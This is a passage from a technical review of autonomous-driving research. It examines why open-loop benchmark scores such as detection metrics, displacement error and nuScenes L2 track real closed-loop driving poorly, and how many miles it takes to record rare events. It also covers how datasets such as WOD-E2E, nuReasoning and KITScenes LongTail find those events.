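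This is the best evidence against the Wayve view, because here a good score on a sub-problem did go with good driving. The detection scores also take only about four minutes to compute, while a driving test takes three days. But the order of the scores is less certain than it looks. With 16 detectors, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.95, which easily includes the other two correlations. The planner-based score was a simple distance between plans, so we can't tell from it how PKL would have done. Including half-trained detectors also widened the range of quality, which tends to raise correlations. And the system got its lane and the state of the traffic lights straight from the simulator, so most of the errors it could make were in detecting objects.

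The two studies are compatible. An average over thousands of objects can rank detectors correctly even if it gives particular mistakes the wrong weight, because a detector that misses fewer distant cars usually misses fewer close ones too. The correlation also gives little indication of how much better detection alone can improve driving. Hawke and colleagues thought that detection was already good enough and that decisions were the bottleneck. If they are right, better detectors would improve driving only up to a point.

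Philion and colleagues found a fault in the scoring. They computed their score from the labels and maps that nuScenes already had, so none of this is evidence of missing data.

### A forecast that changes the future

Suppose a recording shows a human driver waiting to merge while another car approaches in the lane and goes past. A forecaster that expects the other car to slow down scores poorly on this clip. But if a self-driving car used that forecast and pulled out, the other driver might well brake, and the forecast would be correct. The recording shows only what happened after the human driver waited.

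Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested how much this matters. They used SUMMIT, a simulator in which other road users react to the car, to compare eight forecasting methods, from simple extrapolation to neural networks. To avoid a mismatch between real and simulated traffic, they trained the methods on nearly 60,000 scenarios recorded in the same simulator. They paired each method with each of two planners and ran 50 driving scenarios per pairing. One planner simply avoided predicted collisions, while the other allowed for uncertainty and other road users' reactions. The driving score averaged safety, speed and comfort.

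Displacement error on the recorded scenarios had no significant correlation with driving performance. With the more sophisticated planner, driving was slightly better when errors were larger, though this could have been chance. When Tran and colleagues measured the same error during the drives, with other road users responding to the car, it correlated strongly with driving performance for both planners. They attribute 77% of the mismatch between error on the recorded scenarios and driving performance to whether other road users respond to the car for the simple planner, and 70% for the sophisticated one.

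Those percentages measure how far each correction moves the correlation coefficient, so they need not add up to 100. For the simple planner, letting forecasters make several guesses moved the coefficient by 0.70 and the other correction moved it by 0.77, although the whole gap was only 1.00. The two corrections must therefore overlap.

Computing time also mattered. When the simulator ran in real time, a method that assumes everyone keeps a constant speed drove best. It takes about a millisecond and scored 0.75, compared with 0.62 for HiVT, a neural network that takes 24 milliseconds. Even with thirty times as long to plan, a method that assumes constant acceleration did best. Displacement error on a dataset does not measure computing time.

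The experiment tested only eight methods, its simulated drivers followed a model of behaviour, and every forecaster received perfect information about the car's surroundings. It still isolates the cause well, because the same forecasters, error formula and simulator produced opposite results depending on whether the traffic could react. The cause is the lack of reacting traffic, which limits testing more than training.

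### Small errors that lead to unfamiliar places

A car that drifts out of position gives its model views that were rare or absent in the training data, so the model may respond badly and the car may drift further. Tampuu and colleagues call this the distribution shift problem. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound on the resulting error.

Suppose a trip has $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let $\epsilon$ be the share of steps at which the learned model $\hat{\pi}$ chooses a different action from the expert $\pi^{*}$, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a trip, then:

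$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^{*}) + T^{2}\epsilon$$

Until its first mistake, the model meets only situations that the expert would also have met, so its chance of having made a mistake by any given step is at most $T\epsilon$. After a mistake it may be in an unfamiliar situation, and in the worst case every later step has a cost of 1. So each of the $T$ steps adds at most $T\epsilon$ to the expected cost, for a total of at most $T^{2}\epsilon$.

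A model that makes ten decisions a second takes 250 steps in a 25-second scene. If it differs from the expert once in a thousand steps and its mistakes have no after-effects, the expected number of bad steps is 0.25. The bound, which allows for after-effects, is 62.5 bad steps. Doubling the length of the scene quadruples the bound, to 250 bad steps out of 500.

The bound describes the worst case. Errors do less harm in real driving, since a car that drifts a little can usually steer back. The bound also counts any departure from the expert's action as a mistake, which suits a choice between "left" and "right" better than a steering angle. Still, it shows that a low error on an expert's recordings does not guarantee good driving.

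Training can reduce the problem. Tampuu and colleagues describe DAgger, in which the model drives part of the time and an expert supplies the correct action for the situations it gets into. Cheaper methods add side-facing cameras, whose images look as if the car were pointing the wrong way, or disturb the expert's steering so that the recording includes recoveries. Tampuu and colleagues note that disturbing the steering may be too dangerous on real roads. Ordinary recordings of careful drivers contain few recoveries, however long they are.

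Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how loosely a model's error on recordings can be related to how well it drives. They trained 45 end-to-end models to steer a car in CARLA from camera images. The models differed in the amount of training data (from 0.2 to 80 hours), the cameras, the depth of the network and the training method. An expert program handled the throttle and brakes. They tested each model on 25 trips, and their main analysis covers a town and weather absent from the training data.

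Squared steering error on ordinary recordings from a front camera had a correlation of only 0.39 with the share of trips completed. Recordings in which the expert had to recover from disturbances raised this to 0.54. Adding two side cameras, which show views the front camera would see only if the car were pointing the wrong way, raised it to 0.77. Replacing squared error with a measure of whether the model correctly steered left, straight or right gave 0.65 even with ordinary recordings.

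Two of the models had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A single large mistake in a turn can cause a crash but barely raises the average error.

These correlations cover only the better half of the models, because Codevilla and colleagues discarded the half with the largest errors. That makes sense for choosing between good models, but narrowing the range of errors usually lowers a correlation. The models also controlled only the steering.

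*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports a sharper conflict on nuPlan. The benchmark gives each planner an open-loop score for how closely it predicts the human driver's path over eight seconds, and two closed-loop scores from 15-second simulations. Surrounding vehicles replay their recorded movements in one simulation and react by a simple rule in the other. All scores run from 0 to 100.

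| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open: small network given the route's centre line and the car's recent motion | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver: learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN: learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM: car-following rule from 2000 | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed: tries 15 variants of the IDM rule and picks the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |
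| PDM-Hybrid: PDM-Closed with learned corrections after two seconds | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human driver's path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open receives no information about other road users, yet it predicts the human's path better than any other planner in the comparison. When it drives, its own small errors become part of its input, and in one example it leaves the road. IDM may take a different lane from the human and still drive acceptably, but it then gets a poor open-loop score, which measures how closely it matches the human's path.

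PDM-Hybrid is the clearest example in the table. The simulated car uses only the first two seconds of a plan, and PDM-Hybrid's learned corrections apply only to the later part. They doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove. An early version of this planner won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams.

The closed-loop scores also have problems. PDM-Closed picks its trajectories with a formula much like nuPlan's scoring formula, so some of its lead may come from that similarity. It never changes lanes deliberately. All planners received perfect perception. Dauner and colleagues describe the replayed traffic as too aggressive and the reacting traffic as too passive. Even the human driver's own path scores only 80 when the traffic reacts.

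The conflict also appears when traffic is replayed, so the lack of reacting traffic is only part of the problem with recordings. A recording also cannot show what the car would have seen or faced if it had been half a metre to the left. More hours of ordinary driving do little to fill this gap, but a simulator or a set of recorded recoveries can help.

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* cites Zhao and colleagues, who attribute the gap between open-loop scores and driving performance to the different views a model meets when it drives and to a score that rewards something other than good driving. The survey recommends treating open-loop scores as secondary evidence.

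Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, compared displacement error with closed-loop driving scores for SimLingo, a recent driving model, in CARLA scenarios. The correlation was −0.45, so larger errors tended to accompany worse driving, but not reliably. Their own score, which accepts several manoeuvres, had a correlation of 0.59. They compared scenarios driven by one model, whereas Codevilla and colleagues compared different models, so the two studies' figures measure slightly different things. Both suggest that displacement error is informative but too weak a guide for choosing a planner.

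### Planning without looking at the road

In 2023, nuScenes was the standard test of end-to-end planning on real data. Researchers scored three-second planned paths by their distance from the human driver's path (L2) and by how often they overlapped with other objects. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a model that used no cameras or lidar. A small network planned the path from 21 numbers describing the car's last four positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight on.

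Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, the best camera-based model in the comparison. VAD's collision rate was lower, at 0.14% compared with 0.19%, but that difference comes to two or three cases out of 4,819. The collision measure was also crude, because it divided the road into half-metre squares. It counted about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions, though no crash had happened.

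Part of this success came from the command, which gave the model information about the future. The command was "left" or "right" if the car went on to move more than two metres to that side within three seconds. Without it, the error rose to 0.35 metres, still slightly better than VAD's. Zhai and colleagues, who wanted to show that the test was faulty, called their model an impractical toy that could not drive a real car.

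Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* They removed the past positions from the toy model because these came from the human driver and might give away the answer. They also scored all models with one program, which matters because published scores often follow different rules. According to *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024), VAD's official code calculates both L2 and collisions differently from that of UniAD, another well-known model.

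| Model | Camera images | Ego motion as input | L2 (m) | Collisions (%) | Crosses kerb (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | None | Yes | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Small network | None | Yes | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| VAD | Blank | Yes | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
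| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |

With blank images, VAD's ability to detect objects fell to zero, but its planned paths changed little. Halving the speed reading while leaving the images alone raised its error from 0.37 to 3.19 metres. When the speed reading was set to 100 metres per second, VAD planned to cover hundreds of metres in three seconds, whatever the cameras showed. The model had learned to continue its current motion and made little use of the camera images.

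This works because most of the driving is easy to extrapolate. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead. When the car is going straight, its current speed is a good guide to where it will be in three seconds, and a model in training learns to rely on speed long before it learns anything useful from the images.

The table also gives evidence that perception matters. The last column shows how often the planned path crosses the edge of the road, a measure that Li and colleagues added. UniAD, which uses images and map labels, has about half the rate of the small network. They also trained a simple camera model with and without the task of recognising the road layout. The extra task made L2 worse overall, from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, but on turns it cut collisions from 2.25% to 0.78%. Only 13% of the test scenes were turns, so the benefit did not show up in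 the average.

nuScenes has the images, the ego motion and a route, so the shortcut is not a result of missing inputs. What it lacks is enough driving in which the right action differs from continuing as before. That is close to a lack of rare events, but broader, since nobody would call a left turn rare. A good test would also need a better score, because L2 treats 30 centimetres towards a kerb like 30 centimetres towards the middle of an empty lane. A new dataset of rare scenes scored by L2 alone would keep that fault.

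Wagner and colleagues ran UniAD, with no further training, on the test portion of their dataset of a thousand unusual scenes, such as accidents, roadworks and bad weather. Its mean error was 10.9 metres and its median 6.8 metres. Alpamayo 2, NVIDIA's newer model, had a mean error of 2.5 metres. The cars and cameras were also new to UniAD, so the scenes' rarity may explain only part of its error.

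### Joint models and systems that keep their modules

UniAD also supports the case for labelling separate tasks. It detects and tracks objects, forecasts their movement and plans a path within one network. Xu and colleagues describe how it passes internal numerical summaries of the scene between these stages. Its training used the detection, tracking and map labels in nuScenes, so a dataset built for perception helped to train a model for whole driving, and the kerb results suggest that the labels were useful. The KE:SAI model, which learned from object boxes and road layouts before it learned to plan, provides similar evidence.

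But the labels did not help on every measure. Li and colleagues' simple camera model was trained only on the human's path. When neither model received the car's motion, it had a lower L2 error than UniAD (0.55 metres compared with 1.03), but its planned paths crossed the kerb more than twice as often. These numbers are not enough to tell which model drives better, because neither controlled a car in the test.

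Joining the parts into one model doesn't guarantee that they work together either. Many recent driving models write out their reasoning before they plan a path. Wagner and colleagues compared the actions in this text with the path the model then planned. For the most consistent model, every action in the text matched the path in about 50% of scenes, and for the least consistent, 3%. Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths, but they matched its text in only 14% of scenes. When the two disagreed, the text usually described the better action. A single model can therefore explain a scene well and still not use the explanation when it plans.

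Waymo is the most important working counter-example to a strong reading of the Wayve argument, because it runs a commercial driverless service and still uses rules and detailed maps. Rules have also done well in research. According to Dauner and colleagues, all the leading entries in the 2023 nuPlan challenge applied rule-based steps after a learned forecast.

Waymo's success shows that a car built from modules can drive well. It is weaker evidence about public datasets, because Waymo records all the sensors together on its own fleet, tests the whole system on roads and in simulation, and can change one module when another fails. An outside researcher who combines separately published datasets can do none of this. Even so, Wagner and colleagues credit public benchmarks with much of the progress in perception, which was once the main bottleneck. They now see decisions in rare situations as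 the harder problem.

### What each result finds missing

| Evidence | Main finding | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Class lists (Tampuu and colleagues, Hawke and colleagues) | Examples only | Inputs, where a dataset has boxes but no images |
| Detection scores (Philion and colleagues) | People preferred a planner-based score in 79% of disagreements | Nothing in the data; the score ignores context |
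| Detection scores (Schreier and colleagues) | Correlation of 0.85 with driving | Nothing, for one planner in simulation |
| Forecasting (Tran and colleagues) | No significant link between error on recordings and driving | Traffic that reacts |
| Steering (Codevilla and colleagues) | Correlation of 0.39, rising to 0.77 with side cameras | Views from off the human's path |
| Planning on nuPlan (Dauner and colleagues) | Best path prediction, poor driving | Any response to the car's own movement |
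| Planning on nuScenes (Zhai and colleagues, Li and colleagues) | Good scores without images | Varied and rare driving, and a score that notices kerbs |
| Rare scenes (Wagner and colleagues) | Displacement error only partly tracks driving | A score that accepts more than one good path |

These experiments support Wayve's general complaint well for forecasting and planning, but less well for detection. They give less support to its proposed remedy, rare-event data. Such data would address the nuScenes result most directly, but would do little for the forecasting and nuPlan results. The recordings fall short there because nothing in them responds to the car, and recordings of rare events have the same limitation. None of the experiments added rare events to a model's training data and measured whether it then drove better.

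## How much driving it takes to record rare events, and how they are found

In 2021 Wayve's researchers asked companies to share rare-event data. Some arithmetic shows why university researchers can't easily collect such data themselves.

### Miles per event

Suppose a car meets one kind of event once in every $N$ miles on average, and that each meeting is independent of the others. The chance that it drives $M$ miles without meeting the event at all is:

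$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{M} \approx e^{-M/N}$$

If an event happens independently on average once every $N$ miles, the chance of driving $M$ miles without recording one is $e^{-M/N}$. This chance is 37% after $N$ miles and falls to 5% when $M = N\ln 20$, or about $3N$. For an event that happens every 10,000 miles, a car therefore has to drive about 30,000 miles to have a 95% chance of recording it at least once. That distance yields three examples on average, but may yield only one. For a 95% chance of recording at least ten examples, the car has to drive about $16N$ miles, and for at least a hundred, about $117N$.

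The long tail of rare driving situations contains many kinds of event. If there were 1,000 kinds and a car encountered each once per million miles on average, it would encounter one of them about every 1,000 miles. Yet after a million miles, it would still have missed about 370 of the kinds and encountered another 370 only once. After three million miles, it would still have missed about 50.

The formula also assumes that the event is equally likely on every mile, which is rarely true. A fleet that operates only in Phoenix will not record a car sliding on ice, however far it drives.

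For fatal crashes the numbers become very large. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If $R$ is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, then the number of miles for a confidence level $C$ is:

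$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles at the time, or one per 92 million miles, so the $3N$ rule gives about 275 million miles for 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The required distance has hardly changed. The US road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which puts the distance at 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, or 303 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, which follows a separate series, gives 1.12 for the first half of 2026, or 267 million miles. These rates count deaths rather than crashes, and one crash can kill several people or involve several cars,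 so they are only a rough guide to how often a recording car would be in a fatal crash.

Jain and colleagues at Lyft hoped that hundreds of millions of ordinary miles would supply the rare events. At about one death per 100 million miles, 300 million miles would include about three deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate to within 20% takes 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would need 400 years to cover that distance. NVIDIA's 1,727 public hours come to about 43,000 miles at the same speed, and the chance that a random sample of that length includes a death is about one in 2,000.

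### Learning from a few examples

A model may learn little from rare events even when its training data contain them. Liu and Feng (2024) give a mathematical reason in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. A training program repeatedly takes a batch of clips and calculates the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. The gradient is an average over the batch, so it varies between batches.

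Let $B$ be the set of rare events that matter and $P(B)$ their share of the data. Liu and Feng compare the usual estimate of the gradient, $\tilde{\mu}$, with an estimate $\hat{\mu}$ that counts every ordinary clip as zero. They assume that the ordinary clips cancel out on average, so both estimates are right on average. They also assume that rare clips produce gradients of about the same size as ordinary ones. Then, for each parameter $k$:

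$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{\mu}_k) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{P(B)}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}_k)$$

Rare clips account for only a share $P(B)$ of the average squared gradient. The other clips add nothing useful on average, but they add almost all of the noise. If rare events make up 0.03% of the data, the usual gradient estimate has more than 3,300 times the variance of one computed from the rare clips alone. Since variance falls in proportion to batch size, the batch would have to be more than 3,300 times as large to give an equally steady direction.

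Liu and Feng write that the variance grows exponentially with rarity, which they define as a logarithm, $r = -\log_{10}P(B)$, so making the events ten times as rare makes the variance about ten times as large.

Liu and Feng's assumption that ordinary clips cancel out suits their own example, in which a model learns to make simulated cars drive dangerously and has nothing to learn from safe moments. It suits a driving model less well, since ordinary clips teach it to stay in lane and follow other cars. Liu and Feng say they need the assumptions for a clean theorem, but that they are not strictly necessary in practice. Their remedy also depends on knowing which clips are the rare ones, which they call "non-trivial".

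They also warn that common cases in safety-critical perception often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for unbalanced data can handle ratios below about a thousand to one. The problem gets harder as cars become safer, because there are fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

### Near misses as a substitute

A near miss is an event that almost became a crash, and near misses are much more common than crashes. The best-known count comes from *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006), which fitted 100 cars in and around Washington, DC, with video cameras and motion sensors and had 241 people drive them as usual for about a year. The study recorded almost 43,000 hours of driving over roughly two million miles.

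Dingus and colleagues defined a near-crash as a situation that forces someone to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre, close to the limits of what the vehicle can do. To find near-crashes, a program searched for signs such as very hard braking and saved the 60 seconds before each one and the 30 seconds after it. Trained staff then watched the clips. Dingus and colleagues tried to replace the staff with numerical rules alone but concluded that this was not feasible, because the car's movements in near-crashes were virtually identical to those in some common, harmless situations.

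The 100-car study recorded 82 crashes, of which only 15 were reported to the police. Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005) also lists 761 near-crashes and 8,295 incidents that called for a milder evasive manoeuvre. It counts any physical contact as a crash, including hitting a kerb. These totals work out at one crash every 24,000 miles, one near-crash every 2,600 and one incident every 240. The report by Dingus and colleagues describes near-crashes as 15 times as frequent as crashes, but the totals give a ratio of about nine.

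At one near-crash every 2,600 miles, the $3N$ rule requires only about 8,000 miles of driving, which a university could record. Public datasets still contain few near-crashes. At one per 57 hours, the 120 hours of nuPlan that have sensor data would include about two, and NVIDIA's 1,727 hours about 30. The real numbers are probably lower, because hired test drivers are presumably more careful than the volunteers, some of whom drove aggressively or while drowsy.

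Near misses have one advantage over crashes as training data. Dingus and colleagues point out that in each near miss a driver escapes by a successful manoeuvre. Recordings of careful driving lack such recoveries.

But near misses differ from crashes in more than severity. All 14 of the study's crashes with a vehicle ahead happened when that vehicle had stopped, while near-crashes and incidents of this kind mostly involved a moving one. A model trained only on the near-crashes would have fewer examples of the situation that led to collisions. Drivers had also looked away from the road just before almost 80% of crashes and 65% of near-crashes. Software has other weaknesses, so a collection of human near misses may leave out many situations that are difficult for it.

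### How Waymo searched its recordings

Waymo's fleet drives enough to record many rare events, so the difficulty is finding them. Xu and colleagues describe how they found such events for WOD-E2E, Waymo's end-to-end dataset.

The researchers started with 11 categories, including construction, cyclists, cut-ins, special vehicles, debris on the road, "Spotlight" for hand-picked challenging scenes, and "Others". For most categories, they wrote rules for a program to apply to Waymo's automatic labels, which include detected objects, their tracks, their predicted movements and a map. For "cut-ins", for example, one rule finds cases where a vehicle in a neighbouring lane moves aggressively across the path of the Waymo car. For "Spotlight", according to the supplementary material, they had Google's Gemini, a language model that also takes images, search the database for particular unusual objects.

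Xu and colleagues tested the method on 6,391,012 miles of recent recordings. The automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then watched the results and kept 30%, about 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the original distance.

The 0.03% figure is a share of miles, not a frequency of events. If a rare event lasts 20 seconds, a car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers about 0.14 miles during it, so 0.03% of miles means one event roughly every 430 miles, or about every two weeks for someone who drives 10,000 miles a year. At 60 miles per hour, it would be one every 1,000 miles. By this rough estimate, Waymo's rare events are more common than the near-crashes in the Washington study and less common than the milder incidents. The categories are consistent with this estimate, since they include merging on a freeway and overtaking on a narrow road as well as fires beside the road and cyclists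 who lose control.

The share can still indicate how little rare driving ordinary datasets contain. The table treats 0.03% of the miles as 0.03% of the hours.

| Recordings | Hours | Rare driving at 0.03% |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 5.5 | 6 seconds |
| NAVSIM training split | About 14 | 15 seconds |
| nuPlan with sensor data | 120 | 2 minutes |
| Waymo Open Motion | 574 | 10 minutes |
| NVIDIA's public set | 1,727 | 31 minutes |
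| NVIDIA's training data for Alpamayo | 80,000 | 24 hours |

These estimates are probably too low for some datasets. The nuScenes and Waymo Open Motion teams deliberately chose busy or interactive scenes, and cars often slow down for unusual events, so those events take up a larger share of the recorded time. Waymo's search also misses some events. Even if the real amounts were ten times as large, nuScenes would contain only a minute of rare driving.

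WOD-E2E has 4,021 clips, with 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Xu and colleagues put the total at about 12 hours, but 4,021 clips of 20 seconds come to 22.3 hours. The public test clips are cut to 12 seconds to hide the answers, which reduces the total to 19 hours. The 12-hour figure may come from the training clips alone, which total 11.3 hours. The number of clips is therefore a safer measure of the dataset's size.

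Each clip has the car's recent motion, a simple route command and images from eight cameras that cover every direction. The dataset has no lidar data or object boxes. Junctions, debris and pedestrians are the largest categories. The car turns in about 30% of the clips and changes lanes in 10.3%. In most of the rest it goes straight, sometimes braking hard or swerving. Most of the clips come from three cities, which Waymo does not name, and the other cities appear only in the test set. Humans drove in some clips and Waymo's software in others, so the path that a model learns to copy is not always a human's.

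### Checking that the events are rare

To check that the clips were unusual, Xu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the rarity of test scenes from WOD-E2E and other popular end-to-end datasets. They gave it the front-camera images and descriptions of four levels of rarity, and it returned a score from 0 to 100 with its reasons. They then compared the average scores of each dataset's rarest 10% of scenes, rarest 20% and so on. WOD-E2E scored well above the others in every comparison, averaging about 93 for its top 10%.

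The comparison supports the claim that WOD-E2E has more unusual scenes than the others, as expected after so much filtering. It is a weaker measure of rarity, because Gemini's instructions also covered complexity and risk, and a complicated junction can be common. A video also doesn't show how often something happens on the road. Gemini had separately helped to choose some of the clips, so scenes it would rate as unusual were more likely to be included.

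### What the search can miss

The rules search Waymo's labels, so they can find only events that leave some trace in them. If the perception software fails to detect a sheet of glass on the road, a rule about debris will find the clip only if the car's behaviour or another label indicates the event. Developers would most like to have clips like this, because they show what the software can't yet detect.

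Xu and colleagues recognise a similar problem in scoring. They reject one common planning score for rare scenes because it depends on accurate labels for objects that are hard to detect and label, such as a flock of birds. Their search also relies on labels. The Gemini search reduces the problem because it works from a description of an object and doesn't need Waymo's detector to have a class for it, but somebody still has to think of the object.

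The human reviewers saw only the 0.1% that the search had kept, so they could reject false finds but could not recover events the search had missed. The 30% figure therefore measures how often a find was correct, and the number of missed events remains unknown.

Suppose the search misses as many rare events as it finds, so that about 0.03% of the rejected clips contain one. By the $3N$ rule, reviewers would have to watch about 10,000 random rejected clips, or 56 hours of video, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one missed event. That is feasible for a company, but estimating the number of misses with any precision would take dozens of times as long.

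### Driving to where the events are

Researchers without a large fleet can meet rare events more often by choosing where and when to drive. If a route has ten times as many roadworks per kilometre as usual, recording the same number takes a tenth of the distance. Wagner and colleagues took this approach for KITScenes LongTail, the set of unusual scenes on which UniAD did badly. They recorded for two years from late 2023 in south-western Germany, on routes with many construction zones and junctions, and then picked out scenes with bad weather, road closures and accidents.

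The result is 1,000 nine-second clips, or 2.5 hours in total. Each clip includes footage from six cameras that cover every direction, the car's motion, and a written instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right". The researchers set aside 500 clips for training, 100 for validation and 400 for testing.

Besides these hand-picked cases, they counted driving as rare if it was uncommon in nuScenes. About 88% of nuScenes scenes take place in daytime, so they counted night driving as long-tail data. About 90% of its manoeuvres are driving straight or ordinary turns, so they also counted overtaking. They counted lane changes above 100 kilometres per hour because no car in nuScenes goes much faster than 60. They also included some ordinary driving at junctions to test whether models follow instructions.

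This is a sensible way to find what earlier datasets lack, but night driving and motorway overtaking aren't rare on the road. A poor score on KITScenes may therefore mean that a model has trouble with unusual events, or simply that its training data contained little night or motorway driving. Targeted driving also works only for events with a predictable place or time, such as roadworks or snow, and not for events like a lorry dropping its load.

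### Asking a language model to watch the video

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relied more heavily on a language model. The researchers, from the self-driving company Motional and the University of California, Los Angeles, started with recordings that Motional's engineers had already filtered. They cut these into more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds and gave Gemini 3.1 Pro one front-camera image for each second of a clip. Gemini described the scene and what the car did, named anything unusual, chose from 14 types of scene and scored the clip from 1 to 10. Human experts then reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 82% of them as valid.

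The final nuReasoning dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each from several US cities, including Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. Huang and colleagues give the total as about 105 hours, which matches the 19,000 clips for training and validation. The private test set of 1,000 clips adds about five and a half hours. Each clip has images from several cameras, lidar data, maps, object boxes, the car's motion and its route, so nuReasoning is more complete than WOD-E2E.

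Gemini's high approval rate from the experts doesn't show that it searches better than Waymo's rules, because the two teams started from different material and applied different standards. Motional's researchers ended up with about one clip for every five candidates, even though 44% of the scene types in the candidate pool were normal driving. About 81% of the final clips had fairly mild scores of 5 or 6, which means that something unusual made the car slow down, yield or leave more room, without an immediate near-conflict. Only 0.4%, or about 80 clips, scored 9 or 10, the range for imminent collisions and highly unusual hazards. Roadworks make up a large share of the total.

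The most important choice was to require that the unusual thing change how the car drove. A cow beside the road doesn't count unless it makes the car brake. This rule removes many clips that look odd but teach nothing about driving. It also tends to remove clips in which the car should have reacted but didn't. If the driver or software failed to notice a child between parked cars and drove past at full speed, the instructions would steer Gemini towards giving the clip a low score.

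A video-based search avoids the blind spots of Motional's detector but has others. Gemini's front-camera footage doesn't show a motorcycle coming up from behind, and at one image per second it may miss a brief swerve. The instructions also included judging how rare each scene was "in standard driving datasets", so nuReasoning, like KITScenes, measures rarity partly against older research data.

### Searching for failures

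Another approach is to search for clips that the driving system handles badly, whether or not they look unusual. Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, has built a tool called Meteor for this. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) describe it as a data-scientist agent, a program that does some of a human specialist's analysis. They argue that adding data, computing power and parameters is useful but too slow when the goal is an extremely low error rate in rare situations, so they separate finding failures from fixing them.

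Mobileye's *Diagnosing the Long Tail* calls Meteor "a hypothesis-driven data mining engine", meaning it searches the company's recordings for particular suspected weaknesses. More than eight million vehicles send Mobileye data every day. In 2022 Mobileye announced an earlier search tool that let engineers type a description of a scene and get thousands of matches from 200 petabytes of recordings within seconds.

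Liu and Feng mention a related idea from Tesla, called shadow mode, but note that the literature gives no details. The software plans in the background while a person drives, and the car flags moments when the plan differs from what the driver does. In principle, this method can find events that the perception software missed. For example, if the driver brakes for a sheet of glass that the software didn't detect, and the software would have carried on, the car flags the clip.

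Searching for failures spends less effort on odd scenes that the system already handles, but the clips it finds depend on the system tested, which is a drawback for research. A clip that makes Mobileye's software fail may be easy for an end-to-end model from another laboratory, and it may stop being useful once Mobileye fixes the fault. A public benchmark made this way would probably become outdated sooner than one based on types of event.

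### Accident and hazard datasets for one task

Drivers record far more crashes than any research fleet could, because many cars have dashcams and people post the footage online. DADA-2000 contains 2,000 such accident videos and records of where people looked while watching them, collected to study whether a driver's attention can help predict an accident. The videos come from a single front camera and include no route or measurements of the car's motion, so they can't directly train a model that expects images from all around the car. Some researchers now try to generate the missing views with software.

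Crash footage is also of limited use for planning. The recorded path often ends in the accident, so a model should not imitate it. A near miss supplies a better path to use as the target.

Other datasets have similar gaps. CODA is a test set for object detectors, with 1,500 scenes of unusual objects taken from existing driving recordings, including KITTI and nuScenes. The TUM Traffic Accident dataset uses cameras and lidars mounted beside a road. These can record a crash without being part of it, but the dataset has no ego vehicle whose driving a model could learn. ROADWork covers roadworks in American cities. Most of its labels are for recognising and describing roadworks, but it also includes paths through them, estimated from video.

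| Dataset | Source of the rare events | Cameras all around the car | Ego motion and route | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E | Rules, Gemini and human review of Waymo's recordings | Yes | Both | Whole driving |
| nuReasoning | Gemini and human review of Motional's recordings | Several cameras | Both | Whole driving, questions about the scene |
| KITScenes LongTail | Chosen routes, then filtering | Yes | Both, as written instructions | Whole driving, reasoning |
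| DADA-2000 | Accident videos from the internet | No | Neither | Predicting accidents, driver attention |
| CODA | Unusual objects in older recordings | No | Not part of the test | Object detection |
| TUM Traffic Accident | Roadside sensors | No ego vehicle | Neither | Detecting accidents and road users |
| ROADWork | Filming of roadworks | No | Estimated path only | Recognising roadworks, finding a way through |

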